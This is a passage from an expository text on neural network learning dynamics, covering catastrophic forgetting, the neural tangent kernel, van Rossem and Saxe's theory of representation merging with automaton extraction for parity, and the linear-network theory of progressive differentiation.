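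Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe the loss can be. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reviews their experiment. They first trained a network on the 17 sums that add 1 to a number from 1 to 9, in either order, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that add 2. Within five learning trials, the share of correct answers on the first set had dropped from 100% to 20%. After five more it was 1%, and after 15 trials in all it was zero. (The sums 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 belong to both sets, so these figures presumably leave them out.)

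McCloskey and Cohen called this catastrophic interference, to distinguish it from the mild interference that everyone expected. French cites an experiment by Barnes and Underwood in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables and gradually forgot the first pairs. When McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task, it again lost the first pairs abruptly.

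Addition is hard for the network because the two sets are so similar. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 share a number but need different answers, so their overlap does harm, though it would help if the answers were related.

A network that gives wrong answers to old examples may still retain some of what it learned from them. Early studies counted an answer as forgotten if any output unit was more than 0.5 from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old examples, and found that relearning was often very quick. A modest change in the readout weights can make the outputs wrong while leaving the hidden patterns largely usable, which would explain the fast relearning. French adds that later work found cases in which the network had lost more of what it learned.

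French argued that the main cause of forgetting is overlap between hidden patterns, which is the h_A·h_B term in the formula. His remedy, activation sharpening, slightly raises the activity of the most active hidden units for each pattern and lowers the activity of the others. Different examples then use mostly different units, so the dot products between their patterns shrink. This significantly reduced forgetting when there were not too many patterns to learn. The ALCOVE network gets a similar result by design, because each of its hidden units responds only to inputs near a particular point.

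The remedy also reduces how much learning one example helps with another, because both the help and the interference depend on the same dot product. French reports that networks with few active hidden units generalise less well to new examples and are worse at telling examples apart. McRae and Hetherington avoided this tradeoff for highly regular material by first training a network on a random sample from the domain, after which new examples no longer caused catastrophic interference. New examples from such a domain mostly resemble what the network has already learned, so they produce small errors and need only small weight changes.

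The problem has persisted since the small networks of the 1980s. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review of the field, concludes that deep networks still tend to catastrophically forget what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

### The neural tangent kernel and local elasticity

The two-layer linear formula is a special case of a rule that holds for any network trained by gradient descent. For a network with one output f(x), a small step on A changes the output for B by

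Δf(B) = −η K(A, B) e, where K(A, B) = Σ (∂f(A)/∂w)(∂f(B)/∂w)

and the sum runs over all the weights. The reasoning takes two lines. The step changes each weight w by −ηe times the effect of w on A's output, and each such change then alters B's output in proportion to the effect of w on B. Two exemplars interact strongly if their outputs depend in similar ways on the same weights. For the two-layer linear network with readout weights w₂, the sum works out as

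K(A, B) = h_A·h_B + (x_A·x_B)(w₂·w₂)

which is the earlier result for a single output. Jacot and colleagues named K the neural tangent kernel in 2018. If K stayed the same throughout training, it would determine how every output changed, and the final response to a new input would be a sum of contributions from the training examples, much as in an exemplar model. The network would still not store the examples separately.

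In most networks, K changes as the weights do. In the worked example, K(A, B) was −0.01, −0.06, 0.06 and 0.09 before the four successive steps. This change was the learned similarity. van Rossem and Saxe (2024) point out in *When Representations Align* that exact solutions based on the kernel hold only for infinitely wide networks with relatively large starting weights, in which the data do not shape the hidden patterns. A fixed kernel therefore describes how examples affect one another's outputs, but not how training makes their hidden patterns alike.

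The nonlinear activation function also matters for which examples interact. With rectified linear units, a hidden unit that is off for B has no effect on B's output, and small changes to its weights have none either. K then becomes a sum over the hidden units j that are on for both exemplars:

K(A, B) = Σⱼ [h_Aⱼh_Bⱼ + w₂ⱼ²(x_A·x_B)]

If two inputs turn on entirely different hidden units, a training step on one does not change the output for the other, even if the inputs overlap. In a linear network, dissimilar inputs can strongly affect each other. If input B is the exact opposite of input A, a step that raises the output for A lowers the output for B by the same amount. In a network of rectified linear units without biases, A and B turn on different hidden units, so the step leaves the output for B unchanged.

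He and Su (2020) call this selective influence local elasticity: a training step on one example barely changes the network's response to dissimilar ones. According to van Rossem and Saxe, experiments have found this tendency in nonlinear networks that perform classification. McCloskey and Cohen's addition problems show how much learning new examples can still damage the response to similar old ones. If distant examples barely affect one another, much of what happens in the hidden layer depends on examples whose patterns are already close. This is why van Rossem and Saxe begin their analysis with just two examples.

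## When two examples merge or separate in the hidden layer

Suppose a linear network has one hidden unit and a readout weight of 1, and two examples, A and B, both have a target output of 1. A's hidden activity is 1, so its output is correct. B's hidden activity is 0.6, so its output is 0.4 too low. Raising the readout weight to 1.67 would correct B, but A's output would then be 1.67. Moving B's hidden activity to 1 corrects B without affecting A and gives the two examples the same hidden pattern.

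The theory of van Rossem and Saxe generalises this case. When two examples have the same target and nearby patterns, moving one pattern towards the other is often the fastest way to reduce the error. When the targets differ, the patterns must separate, because one pattern can produce only one output. The theory predicts how far apart the two patterns will be at the end of training and assumes very little about the network's architecture.

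### Replacing the network with slopes

The derivation starts by splitting the network at a hidden layer into an encoder, which turns an input into a hidden pattern, and a decoder, which turns the hidden pattern into an output. Either may contain many layers. The theory treats both as smooth functions, so a small change in each function's input makes a small change in its output. It also assumes high expressivity, meaning the network is large and complex enough for training to reshape both functions freely.

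Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is almost a straight line. If two patterns are close together, tables of slopes can therefore stand in for the encoder and the decoder in the region between them:

dh = D_h(x₂ − x₁)  and  dy = D_y dh

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two inputs, dh is the difference between their hidden patterns, and dy is the difference between the network's current outputs for them. D_h holds the slopes of the encoder and D_y those of the decoder. If y₁ and y₂ are the targets, training should make dy equal y₂ − y₁.

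In a real network, gradient descent changes the weights, and the slopes change as a result. The theory applies gradient descent to the slopes themselves, as if the network could adjust each of them directly:

dD_h/dt = −(1/2τ_h) D_yᵀ[dy − (y₂ − y₁)](x₂ − x₁)ᵀ

dD_y/dt = −(1/2τ_y) [dy − (y₂ − y₁)] dhᵀ

The left-hand sides are rates of change during training. These equations have the same form as the updates for W₁ and W₂ in a two-layer linear network, with the difference between two examples replacing a single example. The two effective learning rates, 1/τ_h for the encoder and 1/τ_y for the decoder, represent everything else about the architecture. This substitution is the theory's main assumption, and van Rossem and Saxe don't derive it from the behaviour of the weights.

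One more simplification gives an equation for the distance alone. If the two patterns move only straight towards or straight away from each other, then

d‖dh‖²/dt = −(1/τ_h) ‖x₂ − x₁‖² w,  where w = ‖dy‖² − dy·(y₂ − y₁)

‖dh‖, the length of the vector dh, is the distance between the two hidden patterns. The patterns approach each other when w is positive and separate when it is negative. Suppose the outputs differ by 0.2. If the targets are the same, w is 0.04 and the patterns approach. If the targets differ by 1 in the same direction as the outputs, w is 0.04 − 0.2 = −0.16 and the patterns separate. If the outputs instead differed by 1.5, more than the targets do, w would be 2.25 − 1.5 = 0.75 and the patterns would approach.

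### The final distance

Training can change the difference between two outputs by moving the hidden patterns or by changing how strongly the decoder responds to the distance between them. This responsiveness, or gain, is g = ‖dy‖/‖dh‖. In the theory, the two quantities change together, so that

‖dh‖² − k g²  stays constant, with k = (τ_y/τ_h)‖x₂ − x₁‖²

The constant is called A_high. It depends on the inputs and on the state of the network before training, marked by (0):

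A_high = ‖dh(0)‖² − (τ_y/τ_h) ‖x₂ − x₁‖² ‖dy(0)‖²/‖dh(0)‖²

Once training has made the outputs correct, g‖dh‖ equals ‖y₂ − y₁‖. Substituting this into the constant gives a quadratic equation for the squared distance, and its solution is

‖dh‖² = ½A_high + √(¼A_high² + A_low²)

where

A_low = √(τ_y/τ_h) ‖x₂ − x₁‖ ‖y₂ − y₁‖

A_low combines the distance between the inputs with the distance between the targets, and does not depend on the starting weights. When the starting weights are small and the targets differ, A_low determines nearly all of the final distance in the hidden layer. When the starting weights are large, A_high determines nearly all of it.

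| A_high | A_low | Final squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2 | 100.04 |
| −100 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the targets hardly matter because the patterns start far apart and the decoder can learn the right output for each one where it is. In the third row, the patterns end up close together, and a very steep decoder produces the required difference in output.

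A_low is zero in the last two rows because the two examples have the same target. Their outputs must become equal, so either the distance between the patterns or the gain must shrink to zero. During training, ‖dh‖² and kg² fall by equal amounts, so whichever starts smaller reaches zero first. The patterns merge if the distance reaches zero first, but stop moving while still some distance apart if the gain term does. A merger therefore requires both identical targets and a negative A_high.

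For example, suppose two inputs are 0.5 apart and have the same target, and the two learning rates are equal, so k is 0.25. The hidden patterns start 0.1 apart. If their outputs start 0.01 apart, the gain is 0.1 and A_high is 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075. The patterns end up 0.087 apart, only slightly closer than they began. If the outputs start 0.03 apart, the gain is 0.3, A_high is −0.0125, and the patterns merge. If the targets differed by 1, the patterns would separate to a distance of about 0.7 in either case. Two patterns with the same target can therefore remain close, compared with patterns whose targets differ, without strictly merging.

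### Tests on deep networks

van Rossem and Saxe first tested the theory on networks trained on just two examples. Their default network had 20 hidden layers of 500 units, and they measured patterns in the layer halfway through. They also tried convolutional layers, connections that skip layers, a network with only two hidden layers, narrower layers, and several activation functions. For each network, they fitted the two effective learning rates to three curves: the squared distance between the hidden patterns, the squared distance between the outputs, and w. The theory matched all three well in every network.

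Equations with two adjustable constants might fit almost any simple curve, so the researchers also fitted four altered versions to the default network, including one with an extra factor of two and one missing a term. The fitting error was 0.92 for the original equations and between 2.99 and 16.61 for the altered ones. In a stricter test, they fixed the constants using one pair of input and target distances, then predicted the final hidden distance for other pairs.

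In the default network, the theory was accurate only in the second half of the layers. With small starting weights, each layer shrinks the distances between patterns. Two patterns therefore start training close together in the later layers but may be far apart in the earlier ones, where linear approximations are poor. The theory failed for the same reason when the starting weights were very large.

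For XOR, the theory predicts that with small starting weights, the inputs 01 and 10 will merge, as will 00 and 11, because each pair shares a target. Both pairs merged in the highly expressive 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a network with a single hidden layer.

The smaller network's single hidden layer could not have merged both pairs of examples and still solved the task. Its units used leaky rectified linear activation, which always rises when its input rises, so a unit has the same activity for two examples only if its weighted inputs add up to the same total. For 01 and 10, this requires the unit's two incoming weights to be equal. For 00 and 11, it requires them to add up to zero. Both conditions hold only if both weights are zero, and then the unit responds identically to all four inputs. Several layers of such units can merge both pairs in stages.

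MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a harder test because each image interacts with thousands of others. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with four hidden layers 50 times from different random weights, then averaged the hidden distances between the first 100 images across the runs. The correlation between these averages and the theory's predictions was 0.703, or 0.512 when pairs of images of the same digit were excluded.

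The lower correlation, 0.512, is a better test of the theory's finer predictions, because almost any account of a successful classifier would predict that images of the same digit lie closer together than images of different digits. If the targets were one-hot, as is usual for this task, all pairs of different digits had equally distant targets, so the theory's predictions for those pairs differed mainly because some images were closer together than others to begin with. That initial similarity could explain some of the correlation even if the theory were wrong about how training moves the patterns.

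These correlations also involve a correction that is not part of the theory. The formula treats each pair separately, so it can predict that A is close to B and B is close to C, but that A is far from C, which is geometrically impossible. To reduce such conflicts, van Rossem and Saxe adjusted each predicted distance using the predictions for nearby images, a method they call somewhat arbitrary.

The derivation assumes ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, the theory fitted the course of training poorly, especially near the start. It still predicted the final arrangement of patterns well, including the mergers in the XOR task.

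### Counting ones in a sequence

Mergers have larger consequences in a recurrent network, because each hidden pattern helps to produce the next one. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies these mergers with the streaming parity task. The network reads a sequence of zeros and ones and must output 0 if the number of ones so far is even and 1 if it is odd.

Tiňo and colleagues showed that an untrained recurrent network groups sequences by their most recent symbols. This grouping does not help with this task, because any two sequences that differ in a single symbol require opposite outputs. For example, 0011 and 1011 require opposite outputs even though they end in the same three symbols. To solve the task with shared patterns, the network has to separate many sequences that start out close together and bring together others that look quite different.

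The network had 100 recurrent hidden units and small starting weights. Van Rossem and Saxe trained it on all of the roughly 2,000 sequences up to length 10, without regularisation such as weight decay. Its error also went to zero on much longer sequences, which they tested up to length 10,000, even though the training error did not penalise mistakes on sequences longer than 10 symbols.

Applying the theory to this network required changing the encoder. The symbols 0 and 1 have no intermediate values, so there is no smooth path from one input sequence to another. In the revised theory, training moves the two hidden patterns directly. The decoder also has a separate function for each string of symbols that might follow, because a recurrent network's current pattern affects all its later outputs.

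The formula for the final distance keeps the same form, but A_low now depends on the targets for every continuation in the training data. It is zero only if the two sequences require the same output now and after every such continuation. A merger also needs a negative A_high, which roughly means that

N·Gⁿ⁻ᵐ > C

N is the number of continuations in the training data, m the length of the shorter of the two sequences, and n the length of the shortest continuation. G is the average factor by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between patterns, and it is less than 1. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

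More continuations make a merger more likely because moving one pattern can correct the outputs for all of them. Longer sequences also make it more likely because their patterns start closer together. In the parity data, n is 0 because the network must also give an output when nothing is added to a sequence. Suppose each step shrinks distances to a tenth. For two sequences of length 3, 255 continuations keep the total length within ten symbols, and the left-hand side is 255 × 10³, or 255,000. For two sequences of length 6, only 31 continuations fit, but the left-hand side is 31 × 10⁶, or 31 million, so the longer pair meets the condition more easily despite having fewer continuations.

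The experiment matched this pattern, with mergers starting only above a certain sequence length. In total, 103,460 pairs merged, and the two sequences in each pair agreed on all possible future outputs.

This perfect agreement is partly expected. The network had learned the training data, and two sequences with the same pattern must get the same output, so merging sequences with different parities would have caused errors. The theory still has to explain why sequences with the same parity merged, since a network with 100 hidden units could give each of 2,000 sequences its own pattern and also make no errors on the training data.

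### From mergers to a finite automaton

A deterministic finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, each with an output. It starts in one state, and at each step the current state and the input symbol determine the next one. Computing the parity of the number of 1s in the input takes two states, one for even and one for odd. A 1 switches between them, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged.

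To extract an automaton from the recurrent network, van Rossem and Saxe treated the hidden pattern after each sequence as a state. They counted two patterns as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the patterns. To find the transitions, they gave the network one more symbol and checked which state it reached. They assigned each state the output that the network gives for its pattern.

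Without any mergers, this procedure produces a tree. The start leads to 0 and 1, these lead to 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the number of branches doubles with each symbol. A merger joins two branches permanently, because if two sequences have the same hidden pattern, adding the same symbols to both always produces the same new pattern.

Suppose that 00 and 11 merge with 0, while 01 and 10 merge with 1. No new states are then needed:

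| State | Output | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | State 0 | State 1 |
| State 0 | 0 | State 0 | State 1 |
| State 1 | 1 | State 1 | State 0 |

For the sequence 1101, the network passes through states 1, 0, 0 and 1, and its final output is 1, which is correct for three ones. A sequence of 10,000 symbols uses the same three states and six transitions, so the extra length can't introduce new kinds of error. Once enough patterns have merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the network's behaviour is fixed for sequences of all lengths. In the experiment, the error fell suddenly at the same time for sequences of different lengths.

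The start state and state 0 in this example behave identically, so one of them is redundant. The trained network also had many redundant states. Short sequences often didn't merge, nor did some longer ones, perhaps because their patterns never came close enough to interact. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method for joining states that no future input can tell apart, reduced the extracted automaton to the two-state machine for parity. The network therefore computed parity correctly, though its hidden layer had more than two patterns for even and odd.

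Parity is a favourable case because the current output determines the state. If two sequences have the same correct output, they will still have the same correct output after any continuation. In other tasks, two states may have the same output now but different outputs later, so the training data must contain a continuation that distinguishes them. Van Rossem and Saxe also trained networks on tasks defined by random automata with up to seven states and report similar results.

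*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) points out that every recurrent network running at fixed numerical precision is a finite automaton. Having finitely many states therefore does not show that a network has found a compact solution. A network with D hidden units stored in k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. For 100 units at 32 bits, the limit is 2³²⁰⁰, far more than any training set could cover. Mergers matter because they reduce the states the network uses to a number the training data can cover.

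Two patterns within the distance threshold count as one state but may still differ slightly, and a recurrent network could amplify such differences over many steps. In that case, the extracted automaton only approximates the network. For parity, the correct outputs at length 10,000 suggest that the differences did not accumulate, but shorter tests can be misleading. In *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), recurrent networks generalised perfectly or almost perfectly on 92.6% of a set of automaton tasks. On two other tasks, the networks were perfect on sequences somewhat longer than those in training, but accuracy began to fall at lengths of about 300 and 345 and dropped to chance.

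### Separation before merger

During training on parity, the number of states rose and then fell. The small starting weights put all the patterns close together, so the first extracted automata had only a few states, with random outputs. The automaton then expanded into a complete tree, with a separate state for each training sequence, so a network examined at this stage would have appeared to be memorising its examples. States began to merge when the training error reached zero.

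For two sequences that agree on every output, the simple version of the theory predicts that the distance between their patterns in the hidden layer only shrinks, so it does not predict the expansion. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore worked out a second version, with nine equations instead of three, in which the two patterns can move at different speeds. If one moves faster than the other in the same direction, the distance between them grows at first, even if they later merge.

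The network applies its recurrent weights once per symbol, so a change in those weights should move the pattern for a long sequence faster than the pattern for a short one. Pairs of sequences with very different lengths should therefore separate before merging more often, and they did. The average distance between patterns never decreased during training, so the fall in the number of states was not just a result of all distances shrinking below the fixed threshold.

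The merging phase did not always happen. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the size of the training set and the scale of the starting weights, every network learned its training data, but accuracy on sequences of length 100 jumped from chance to perfect only once there were enough data and the starting weights were small enough. Networks with too little data or starting weights that were too large kept the tree.

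### Where the architecture matters

The theory is designed to account for the architecture only through the two effective learning rates. In the parity task, replacing the rectified linear units with hyperbolic tangent units gave similar results. Even a readout with a sudden jump, which breaks the smoothness assumption, gave similar but noisier results.

Transformers fit the theory less well. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a single-layer transformer on subtraction with numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. The number of distinct patterns in its hidden layer kept rising. Something like the earlier sequence of expansion and merger appeared only in the attention matrix, which determines how much each position in the input draws on the others. Even there, the result depended on the distance threshold. A much larger threshold gave a count of one state throughout training, and a much smaller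 one gave a count of every possible state. It is also unclear how mergers in a transformer would form an automaton, since a transformer has no recurrent step.

Small architectural differences can also determine whether a recurrent network works on sequences longer than those it learned. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) examines linear recurrent networks in which each symbol selects a transformation of the hidden pattern. Some versions also add a term that depends directly on the symbol. On tasks such as parity and tracking permutations, the versions with the added term learned sequences of length 32 but failed on longer ones. Versions without the term, with the same width, training data and training budget, learned the exact automaton and were correct up to length 512.

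The failing networks often also contained a correct automaton. In the narrowest networks that could solve the tasks, setting the added term to zero after training, without retraining, restored exact generalisation in 18 of 20 runs. In another experiment, training began from an exact solution with the added term at zero. Training increased the term, and the network could no longer handle longer sequences. A network can therefore contain a correct automaton and still produce wrong outputs if another route through the network also affects them. These experiments do not test the two-point theory directly, but they show an architectural effect on generalisation that its equations leave out.

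### Beyond two examples

The most serious limit that van Rossem and Saxe acknowledge is that their theory describes only pairs, with no clear way to extend it to larger datasets. The parity study treats the hidden layer as pairs of patterns that interact when they come close. It ignores effects that involve many patterns at once, and the fact that the same weights produce all the patterns. These simplifications may do little harm in a task that depends only on which patterns merge. Predicting a whole table of distances is harder, as the correction needed for MNIST shows.

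Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, obtain exact results for four groups of examples together. They do not present this as an extension of the two-point theory, and they make different simplifying assumptions. Their main network is linear, its readout weights are always the best ones for the current hidden patterns, and the groups have a symmetrical arrangement. Each group combines one of two shapes with one of two colours. They ask whether the change in the hidden pattern from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones, and measure this with the cosine α between the two changes. At the end of training,

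α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

Here ν_x measures how much the effect of shape on the inputs depends on colour, relative to the part of that effect shared by both colours. ν_y measures the same thing for the targets. If the four groups have one-hot inputs, ν_x is 1 and the two changes start at right angles in the input. If the targets give the shape and the colour, ν_y is 0 and α reaches 1, so the network represents shape the same way for both colours. If ν_y is 0.25, α is only 0.33.

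Like A_low, this formula multiplies a property of the inputs by the same property of the targets, so both affect the final arrangement. However, Yang and colleagues find that the activation function changes their relative influence. In very wide networks of rectified linear units, α depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in linear networks. Changing τ_h and τ_y in the two-point theory cannot reproduce this shift, because A_low always gives the input distance and the target distance equal weight.

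## Why broad distinctions are learned before fine ones

A network often learns to separate a set of examples into broad groups first, while the members of each group still produce nearly the same pattern of hidden-layer activity, and then splits those groups into subgroups. Psychologists call this order progressive differentiation. They have also reported it in children, who distinguish animals from man-made objects before they distinguish birds from fish.

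### Plants, animals and coherent covariation

In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Rogers and McClelland studied progressive differentiation in a network designed by David Rumelhart. They trained it on facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given an item and a relation, such as "canary" and "can", the network has to turn on the properties that complete the statement, such as "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". Each item has its own input unit, and these units provide the only input to a group of eight hidden units. The inputs therefore contribute no similarity between the patterns in this group, as with the person units in Hinton's family-tree network.

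After 50 sweeps through the training facts, the eight patterns were still much alike, and a cluster analysis found only weak, random structure. After 100 sweeps, the plants had separated from the animals, but the cluster tree still paired the oak with the rose instead of the pine. After 150 sweeps, the tree also had the right subgroups.

Rogers and McClelland trace this order to the readout weights. While all four animals have the same hidden pattern, a weight change that makes "can move" more active for the canary also makes it more active for the other three. All four can move, so the weight changes from different animals add up. "Can fly" is true of the birds but false of the fish, so the changes from the birds and the fish mostly cancel.

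The readout weights also control what the hidden layer learns. The hidden layer receives the error signal W₂ᵀe, so errors on a property have little systematic effect on it until that property's readout weights have begun to form. Once the weights for "can move" have begun to form, errors on that property push the animals' and plants' hidden patterns in opposite directions. This makes "can move" easier to read out, which strengthens its error signal. The same feedback begins for "can fly" only after the patterns for birds and fish have begun to separate.

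A property has the most influence when it varies together with many others. Animals move, have skin and lack roots, so these properties all push the hidden patterns towards the same split between animals and plants. Rogers and McClelland call this coherent covariation and show that it matters more than frequency. Three of the eight items in the training set are yellow and only two have wings, but the network learned that the canary has wings well before it learned that the canary is yellow, because colour does not vary consistently with any other property.

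The network learned "can grow", a property that every item has, faster than any other property. But the errors on it were about the same for every item, so they did not help separate the items.

Rogers and McClelland also calculated the covariance between every pair of properties and broke the resulting table into eigenvectors. Each eigenvector gives every property a weight and accounts for as much as possible of the covariance left over by the ones before it. The first distinguished plants from animals, the second birds from fish, the third trees from flowers, and the fourth red from yellow. The network learned these distinctions in close to the same order, but the analysis did not predict how long each one would take.

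### The averaged equations

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derive the timing exactly for the two-layer linear network, h = W₁x and output = W₂h. If the learning rate η is small, the weights barely change during one sweep, so the individual updates can be replaced by their average:

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C_yx − W₂W₁C_x)

τ dW₂/dt = (C_yx − W₂W₁C_x)W₁ᵀ

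C_yx is a table with one row for each property and one column for each input unit. Each entry is the average product of that property's target and that input's activity. C_x holds the average product of the activities for each pair of inputs. The bracket is the difference between the associations in the data and those the network already produces. Time t is measured in sweeps, and τ is 1/(Nη), where N is the number of examples.

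A small example, extended from one that Saxe and colleagues use, has four items and seven properties:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs are one-hot. For simplicity, take this table itself as C_yx, and let C_x have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Averaging over four items would divide both by four, which would only make learning take four times as long.

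### Splitting the table into modes

Singular value decomposition rewrites C_yx as a sum of simpler tables:

C_yx = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + s₄u₄v₄ᵀ

Each term is a mode, an independent pattern of association between a group of items and a group of properties. The vector v gives each item's position on one distinction, u gives the properties that go with that distinction, and the singular value s measures the strength of the association.

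In this example, the singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, and the canary shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For a pattern that treats all items alike, these counts add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, and the singular value is the square root, √7. For animals against plants, the plants count negatively, so the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 and the singular value is √3. For canary against salmon, the salmon counts negatively and the plants are left out, so the sum is 3 − 2 = 1 and the singular value is also 1.

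| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | s | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 2.1τ |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 3.0τ |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.6τ |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 4.6τ |

The learning times come from treating each mode separately. Let p be a mode's strength in W₁ and q its strength in W₂. If the modes start out independent of one another, the averaged equations reduce to

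τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)  and  τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

Each layer's rate of growth depends on the strength of the other layer, which is the dependence Rogers and McClelland described. With small starting weights, p and q are roughly equal, and their product a = pq, the strength of the mode in the whole network, obeys

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, then speeds up, and slows again as a approaches s. The solution is an S-shaped, or sigmoidal, curve that starts at a₀:

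a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

If a mode starts at a small strength ε, the time it takes to come within ε of its final strength is approximately

(τ/s) ln(s/ε)

The times in the table are for ε = 0.01. For the first mode, ln(264.6) is 5.58, and dividing by 2.65 gives 2.1τ. The logarithm changes little from mode to mode, so the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s.

### What happens to the hidden patterns

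Apart from a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged, an item's hidden pattern has one coordinate for each mode, equal to √a times the item's entry in v. The similarity between two items i and j is therefore

h_i·h_j = Σ a v_i v_j

where the sum runs over the modes. For the canary and the salmon, the first two modes each add a/4, because both items have the entry 0.5. The third mode subtracts a/2. If each mode finished before the next began, the patterns would go through three stages:

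| Modes learned | Canary·canary | Canary·salmon | Canary·oak | Cosine, canary and salmon | Cosine, canary and oak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 | 1 |
| First two | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.21 |
| All four | 1.59 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

After the network learns the second mode, the canary and the salmon share one pattern, and the oak and the rose share another. Later modes separate the members of each pair, but the canary stays closer to the salmon than to the oak. The four inputs do not overlap, so all this similarity comes from the targets.

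In practice the stages overlap. With ε = 0.01, the third mode has reached 0.80 by the time the second finishes, and the cosine between the canary and the salmon peaks at about 0.84. Smaller starting weights make the stages more distinct. With ε = 0.000001, the cosine at 5τ is 0.98 for the canary and the salmon and 0.23 for the canary and the oak.

The final hidden patterns differ more from one another than the targets do. The cosine between targets is 0.67 for the canary and the salmon and 0.33 for the canary and the oak. Saxe and colleagues show that a mode contributes to similarity between hidden patterns in proportion to s, but to similarity between outputs in proportion to s², so the strong, broad modes contribute relatively more to similarity between outputs. This relation requires the smallest weights that solve the task. Other weights can produce the same outputs from hidden patterns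 with a different geometry.

Learning in stages also produces temporary mistakes. After the first mode alone, the output for "flies" is 0.25 for every item. Learning the second mode raises it to 0.5 for both animals, and only the third mode brings it to 1 for the canary and back to 0 for the salmon. In between, the network partly associates the salmon with flying, although no training example links the two. With ε = 0.01, the stages overlap, so the salmon's output reaches only about 0.3. Saxe and colleagues compare this mistake with children's claims that worms have bones.

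### Without a hidden layer

A network that connects the inputs directly to the outputs can learn the same table, but not in stages. The strength b of each mode then follows

τ db/dt = s − b

With only one layer of weights, there is no second layer whose strength multiplies the growth, so every mode covers the same fraction of its remaining distance in the same time. A mode comes within ε of its final strength s after τ ln(s/ε), which gives times of 5.6τ, 5.2τ and 4.6τ. The strongest mode takes slightly longer because it has farther to go, but at any moment all four modes have reached the same fraction of their final strength. If the weights start at zero, the output for "flies" given the salmon stays at zero. The stages therefore depend on two layers of weights that must grow together, and they don't require nonlinear units.

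### Broad first depends on the data

Distinctions with larger singular values are learned first, and these are not always the broader ones. Saxe and colleagues showed that broader distinctions have larger singular values when items are generated from a branching tree in which each property has a small chance of changing along every branch. They also constructed cases in which lower-level categories contrast so strongly that the finer distinctions have the larger singular values.

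The four-item example can be changed so that the network learns the distinctions in a different order. If the canary and the oak shared two extra properties, and the salmon and the rose shared two others, the distinction between these new pairs would have a singular value of √5, while the one between animals and plants would stay at √3. The network would then group the canary with the oak before grouping it with the salmon.

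### When the assumptions fail

There is no general solution of this kind for networks with nonlinear units. Stage-like learning does not depend on linearity, since Rogers and McClelland's network had nonlinear units and still learned in stages. However, *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes that proofs of stage-like learning in nonlinear networks cover two-layer networks with particular kinds of training data. It is still an open problem whether the stages persist throughout training, especially in deeper networks.

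Large starting weights can mix the modes and give the two layers unequal strengths, and then the equation for a no longer applies. The network may also start with strong fine distinctions, which it then does not have to learn.

Correlated inputs generally make the modes affect one another, unless the directions in which the inputs vary match the v vectors. In that case, the growth equation becomes τ da/dt = 2a(s − ra), where r is the size of the input variation along the mode's v vector. The early speed still depends on s, but s now includes the variation in the inputs. A network can therefore learn a distinction early because it is prominent in the inputs, even if the targets give it no special weight.

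The theory also assumes plain gradient descent. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses Muon, an alternative that developers have used to train models such as DeepSeek-V4. Muon is designed to give every direction in a weight update the same size. In a simplified version of Muon, all modes grow at the same speed, and a mode of strength s finishes in a time proportional to √s, so the weakest modes finish first.

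For the four items, this would reverse progressive differentiation. While all four modes have equal strength, the dot product between any two items is zero, so the canary is no closer to the salmon than to the oak. The items in each pair become similar only after the weak modes have stopped growing and the strong ones continue to grow.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that learning without the stages can affect generalisation. They trained linear networks to translate from seven input codes to seven output codes for the same four numbers, using a shared hidden layer and only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. Gradient descent and simplified Muon both learned the training pairings perfectly, but only gradient descent also got the untrained pairings right. Its hidden layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs, while simplified Muon's used many more.

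The type of network can also matter. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that networks learned simpler mappings faster in most settings, but a deep image network trained with Adam learned more complex mappings faster.

### Evidence from image classifiers

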